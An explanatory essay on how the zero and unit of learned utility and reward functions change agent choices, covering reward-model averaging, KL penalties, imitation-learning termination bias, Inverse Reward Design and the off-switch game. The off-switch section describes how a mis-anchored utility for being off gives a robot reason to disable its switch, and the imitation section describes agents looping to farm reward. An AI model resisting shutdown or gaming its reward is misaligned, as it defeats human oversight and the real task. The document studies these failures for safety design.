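Anchors and normalisation rules fix the zero and unit of a learned utility function. Whether the zero and unit affect an agent's behaviour depends on how the agent uses the function's values.

### When the scale makes no difference

The scale doesn't affect the choices of an agent that maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function over a fixed set of complete outcomes. An outcome is complete if it includes everything that affects the utility, from the agent's first step to the end. As with Ana's gambles, replacing u with a·u + b changes every option's expected utility from EU to a·EU + b, so the same option stays best.

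This reasoning fails if the agent combines several utility functions, if b is added more times for some options than for others, or if the agent compares its utilities with a number from another scale, such as a penalty or a target.

### Uncertainty between two objectives

Suppose a travel assistant has to book one of four flights for Alice. She said she wanted the shortest flight, but in the past she usually chose cheap ones. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) represents her statement as the reward function −cost − 9·hours and her past choices as −9·cost − hours.

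| Flight | Reward based on her words | Reward based on her bookings | Average | Average if the first reward is tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 | −132 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 | −82 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 | −64 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 | −68 |

If the assistant thinks both reward functions are equally likely to be right, it books the $2 flight. If we triple the first reward function, it books the $6 flight, although that function still ranks all flights and all gambles between them as before. Every flight is best for some multiplier. The assistant books the $1 flight if the multiplier is below 1/7, the $2 flight up to about 1.4, the $6 flight up to about 4.3, and the $9 flight above that.

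A hypothesis affects the choice in proportion to its probability times its scale. Tripling the first function therefore has the same effect as raising its probability from 1/2 to 3/4.

Stuart Armstrong describes an agent's uncertainty about its own values as the problem of comparing people's utilities without the bargaining, because a single agent has no one to threaten or trade with. If the agent assigns probability p to utility function u and 1 − p to v, the obvious objective is p·u + (1 − p)·v, but this sum has no definite meaning until someone fixes the ratio between the units of u and v.

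Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the assistant should allow for reward functions that favour any of the four flights, and check with Alice before booking. If she confirms one of the two original functions, the assistant can get −18 instead of −35, an average gain of 17 points. But to decide whether that justifies interrupting her, the assistant needs to know how many points to subtract for the interruption, which again requires a common scale.

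### Moral uncertainty without theories

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how to act under uncertainty about which moral theory is right. In 2020, Jennifer Carr tried to avoid it by leaving the theories out. Her agent assigns probabilities directly to hypotheses about how valuable each option really is. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the rule as

expected value of an option = sum of λ·P(the option's true value is λ)

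Every λ is a possible value of the same function, the correct one, so the sum doesn't require comparing one theory's values with another's.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the agent still needs a reason to put its hypotheses on one scale. He imagines Extani, who doesn't know whether to follow W. D. Ross or Peter Singer on eating fish. Suppose Singer recommends maximising a function F₁ and Ross recommends maximising F₂. Even if Extani sets the theories aside and considers only the functions, he has no reason to believe that F₁ and F₂ use the same unit.

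Aboodi also describes someone who could justifiably use Carr's rule. Inti has two conflicting intuitions about eating fish. On the first, animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, so she gives eating the fish a value of 1 and avoiding it −1, with 0 for a neutral act such as leaning slightly to the left. On the second, animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. She keeps the same unit, so avoiding the fish stays at −1, because missing a meal she craves is just as bad as before, but eating it falls to −6. If both views are equally likely, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding −1, so she avoids the fish. If she had used a separate scale for the second view that made all its numbers a third as large, she would have eaten the fish, because eating would have had an expected value of −0.5 and avoiding −0.67.

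Inti's comparison is justified because she constructed both hypotheses with the same unit in mind. Calling each one a theory would change nothing, which supports Aboodi's view that avoiding theories doesn't solve the problem. A designer can put a user in Inti's position by asking her to value outcomes under each hypothesis while keeping the value of one loss fixed. Two reward functions from separate sources, such as Alice's words and her bookings, are more like Extani's F₁ and F₂.

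*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* also describes Jacob Ross's proposal to use a difference between two possibilities that the theories do not dispute as the unit. The proposal fails if the theories have nothing in common, for example if one values only happiness and the other only virtue.

A theory that only ranks options can't be included in the average. It could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't represent the bombing as much worse. The paper questions whether a credible moral theory could be so limited. A learned objective can be, because error-free comparisons of outcomes that are certain provide only a ranking.

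### Adding rewards and penalties

Developers often train several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and average their scores. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common practice. Each reward model learns from its own set of comparisons, so its unit depends on how consistent its annotators were. Suppose one response scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 and 0. The first has the higher total, 1 against 0.5. If the harmlessness annotators had been three times as consistent, the first response would have scored −3 for harmlessness, and its total would have been −1, below the second response's 0.5.

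A change of unit can matter even with a single reward model, because training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the language model's behaviour before this stage. The trained policy π maximises the average of

R − β·log(π/π_ref)

where R is a response's reward, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and the reference policy give to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π* is the policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(R/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, this average equals a constant minus β times the average of log(π/π*). That last average is a standard measure of how far π is from π*. It is never negative and is 0 only if π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

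Suppose the reference policy chooses between two answers and gives the better one 1% of the time. The better answer's reward is 0.5 points higher, and β is 0.2, as in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment. Training should multiply the odds of the better answer by e^(0.5/0.2), or about 12, which raises its probability to 11%. If we triple all the rewards, the factor rises to about 1,800 and the probability to 95%.

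The penalty has its own unit, so tripling the rewards has the same effect as dividing β by three. A developer who reuses a value of β with a new reward model may get a policy that is much more or much less cautious than before. Adding a constant to the rewards for one prompt is still harmless, because it changes every response's reward by the same amount.

### Episodes that can end early

A reinforcement learning agent may be able to finish a task in more or fewer steps. Without discounting, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c·T to the total reward for an episode of T steps. Unlike the terms added by potential shaping, these constants don't cancel across steps, so a positive c encourages the agent to delay finishing and a negative c encourages it to finish early.

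Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and gets 10 points for delivering a parcel. It earns 5 points if it delivers the parcel in 5 steps and −40 if it takes 50. Adding 2 to every step changes these totals to 15 and 60, so the robot now earns more by taking longer. A developer who learned the rewards from comparisons of equally long clips could easily make this mistake, because such comparisons don't determine the constant added to each step.

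*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem in a popular way of training agents to imitate an expert. A network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent gets a higher reward the more its steps look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's probability that a step is the expert's, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. The usual programs implicitly assign a reward of 0 to every step after an episode ends.

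Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the effect with an expert that walks from one place to a second and then to the goal. After reaching the second place, the agent could instead walk back to the first and then follow the expert's route. With the reward that is never negative, a fully trained discriminator gives about 0.30 for the step from the first place to the second, 0.48 for the step to the goal, and almost nothing for the step back. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06.

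A better discriminator wouldn't solve the problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a hypothetical perfect one, which gives a fixed positive reward for each step the expert would take and 0 for any other. With the same discount factor, a 20-step expert route is worth about 18 times that reward. An agent that steps forward and back forever gets the reward at every other step, for a total of about 50 times the reward.

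The reward that is never positive has the opposite bias. It suits tasks that the agent should finish quickly, but leads it to stop early in tasks where it should keep going, such as walking. Kostrikov and colleagues found in experiments that such a bias can produce good results even without expert demonstrations. An agent may therefore do well because its reward happens to have the right sign for the task, and not because it has learned anything from the expert.

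*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes two whose rewards differ only by a constant of 2 per step. In both, the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state, which ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the agent should keep going in the first and stop at once in the second. A training method biased towards stopping will do well on the second task and badly on the first.

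Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by also learning a reward for the time after an episode ends. They treat a finished episode as staying in a final state forever, and use the discriminator to estimate whether the expert would be there. Adding c to every reward, including the one for the final state, then adds c/(1 − γ) to every episode, however soon it ends. With γ = 0.99 and c = 2, every episode gains 200 points, so the constant no longer affects the agent's choice. This works because the outcomes now include what happens after the agent stops, and because the expert's demonstrations provide evidence about how good stopping is.

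### Planning for the worst case

An agent that is unsure of its objective may plan for the worst case instead of maximising expected utility. It finds each plan's lowest utility across its hypotheses about the objective, then chooses the plan where that minimum is highest.

| Plan | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Worst case | Hypothesis 2 plus 5 | New worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
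| q | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The agent first picks q. After we add 5 to both utilities under the second hypothesis, it picks p, even though each hypothesis still describes the same preferences. An agent that thought the hypotheses equally likely and maximised expected utility would be indifferent between p and q before and after the change.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* when they used worst-case planning to make a robot cautious. An engineer writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to cross dirt and grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which she forgot to mention. The method treats her reward function as evidence about what she wants, assuming that it probably leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Since that environment had no lava, any penalty or bonus for lava would have led to the same behaviour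 there, so the robot can't tell what she thinks of lava.

Maximising expected reward would ignore this uncertainty, because it gives the same plan as using the average reward for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample possible reward functions and plan for the worst of them. But the evidence doesn't determine each function's zero. Suppose action A is much better than action B under 99 of 100 sampled functions, and slightly worse under the other. If we set B to 0 under every function, A has a negative worst case and the robot picks B. If we set A to 0 instead, the robot picks A.

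They compared three ways of choosing a baseline to count as 0 under every reward function:

- The first uses the starting state, so the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure.
- The second uses the average features of the path that the engineer's reward function produces in training, so the robot tends to fall back on familiar behaviour.
- The third subtracts a measure of how much reward is available under each function, so the robot prefers paths that do well compared with the alternatives.

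The training average was the best baseline in a preliminary test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path. They expect the best baseline to depend on the situation. The choice of baseline mattered less than whether the robot took the worst case separately for each step or once for the whole path. It avoided mistakes more reliably when it took the worst case for each step, because a small sample may include one function that gives lava a low value and another that gives grass a low value, but none that does both.

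In the main experiment, lava covered 5% of the test maps, and robots that used the method entered it less often than robots that took the engineer's reward function literally. But a robot that avoids whatever it doesn't recognise would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The baseline is in effect an anchor that the designer chooses, and it determines what the robot does when it doesn't know what people want.

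### The off-switch game

A robot that is unsure what a person wants may have a reason to let her switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. The paper assigns being off a utility of 0.

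Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6·2 − 0.4·1 = 0.8. If the human knows what the action is worth to her and always chooses correctly, she will allow it when it is worth +2 and stop it when it is worth −1. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6·2 + 0.4·0 = 1.2, a gain of 0.4. The gain comes from her stopping the action only when it is bad. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would be worth no more than the better of acting at once and switching off.

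If we add 2 to both of the action's possible utilities, they become +4 and +1. If we also add 2 to the utility of being off, the game stays the same. But if the utility of being off stays at 0, the robot expects the human to want the action in either case, so it gains nothing from asking her.

| Utility of the action | Utility of being off | Acting at once | Deferring | Gain from deferring | Gain if the human makes mistakes |
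|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 or −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| +4 or +1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| +4 or +1 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 | −0.15 |

The last column uses the same paper's model of human error, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula, with a noise scale of 1, to her choice between the action and switching the robot off. In the last row, the robot expects her to stop the action sometimes and believes she would be wrong every time, so it has a reason to disable the switch.

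A learned reward function can easily produce that row. Comparisons between actions do not determine the offset, so they fit the first and last rows equally well. The developers need comparisons between actions and being off to tell the rows apart. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarises the robot's belief by the probability that the action's utility is positive. This probability is 0.6 in the first row and 1 in the last, so an error in the zero makes the robot certain that the action's utility is positive.

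The unit matters too once the human makes mistakes. If we divide all the utilities in the first row by ten but leave her noise scale at 1, the robot expects her choices to be almost random. Acting at once is then worth 0.08 and deferring only about 0.05. Ignoring the human is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't offer a toddler an off switch. But the robot should decide this from evidence about the person and the stakes, not because we rescaled the utilities without rescaling the noise.

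*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the game to people with bounded rationality and to options they can't compare. If someone can't say whether an action is better or worse than switching the robot off, giving the action any number, with 0 for being off, ranks two options that her preferences leave unranked.

### Reaching a threshold

A designer who doesn't want an agent to pursue its objective without limit might give it a target instead. Suppose outcomes A, B and C are worth 1, 0.6 and 0 to Ana, and the agent maximises the chance of an outcome worth at least 0.5. Given a choice between B for certain and a 10% chance of A with C otherwise, it picks B, which is sure to meet the target. The developers then retrain the reward model, which now scores every outcome 0.2 lower. B scores 0.4 and no longer meets the target, while A scores 0.8 and still does. Unless someone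 lowers the target to match, the agent takes the gamble, although Ana's preferences haven't changed. An agent that maximised expected utility would have chosen B both times.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a threshold in another way. Their method makes rewards below the threshold count for more and gives less and less credit for further gains above it. In their preferred version, which they apply only to harmlessness, a reward r becomes

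- ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above the threshold τ
- 2·(r − τ) otherwise

Suppose one response scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 0 and 1. A plain sum ranks them equally. With τ = 0, the first gets 2 − 2 = 0 and the second gets 0 + ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the second wins. If the harmlessness model had scored everything 5 points higher and τ had stayed at 0, the first would get 2 + ln 5 ≈ 3.6 and the second would get ln 7 ≈ 1.9, so the first would win.

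A language model judged responses from two small language models, one trained with this version and the other on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it rated the first model's responses more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. A search over several settings had selected a threshold of 0. But the comparisons used to train the reward model don't determine which responses score above 0, so another reward model trained on the same data might need a different threshold.

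They also tried transforming the helpfulness reward instead. The table shows how often the judge preferred the resulting model to the one trained on the plain sum, first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness.

| Version | Threshold −5 | Threshold −3 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above the threshold, doubled below | 67%, 49% | 81%, 15% | 48%, 59% |
| Neither | 47%, 57% | 75%, 52% | same as the plain sum |

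Moving the threshold appears to have large effects in the first row. In the second row, the formula reduces to r − τ, so moving the threshold only adds a constant to every response's reward. This can't change which policy is best, yet the harmlessness figure moved from 47% to 75%. Some of the variation in the first row may therefore come from differences between training runs. The invariance of expected-utility maximisation applies to the best policy, which a real training run may not reach.

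### What a specification should state

Someone who gives an agent a learned utility function should also say which outcomes it covers, which outcomes anchor the scale, how its unit compares across situations and people, and what evidence supports each of these. For an assistant that books travel for Alice and a colleague, the specification might include these entries:

| What to state | Example | Evidence or decision |
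|---|---|---|
| Outcomes covered | Every flight, booking nothing, interrupting Alice with a question, being switched off | A list of the ways in which the task can end |
| Anchors | Booking nothing is 0 and a named standard flight is 1 | Alice's choices between flights, booking nothing and gambles on them |
| Unit across situations | An hour saved on a work trip counts twice as much as an hour saved on a holiday | Alice's choices between plans that cover both trips |
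| Unit across people | An hour of the colleague's time counts as much as an hour of Alice's | A decision by their employer |

Booking nothing and being switched off need their own entries because comparisons between flights don't determine their utilities. The last row is a decision about fairness, and the specification should label it as one and name who made it.

The developers should also express targets and penalties in terms of the anchors. If a retrained reward model scores booking nothing at 3 and the standard flight at 8, they can subtract 3 from each score and divide the result by 5, so 5.5 becomes 0.5. A target of 0.5 then still means halfway between the two anchors, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy keeps roughly the strength they intended.

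If the evidence gives only a range for a unit, developers can put the range in the specification and test whether the agent's choice changes within it. The $2 flight is best when the multiplier on the reward based on Alice's words is between 1/7 and about 1.4. If the evidence allows a multiplier of 3, the assistant should ask her before booking.
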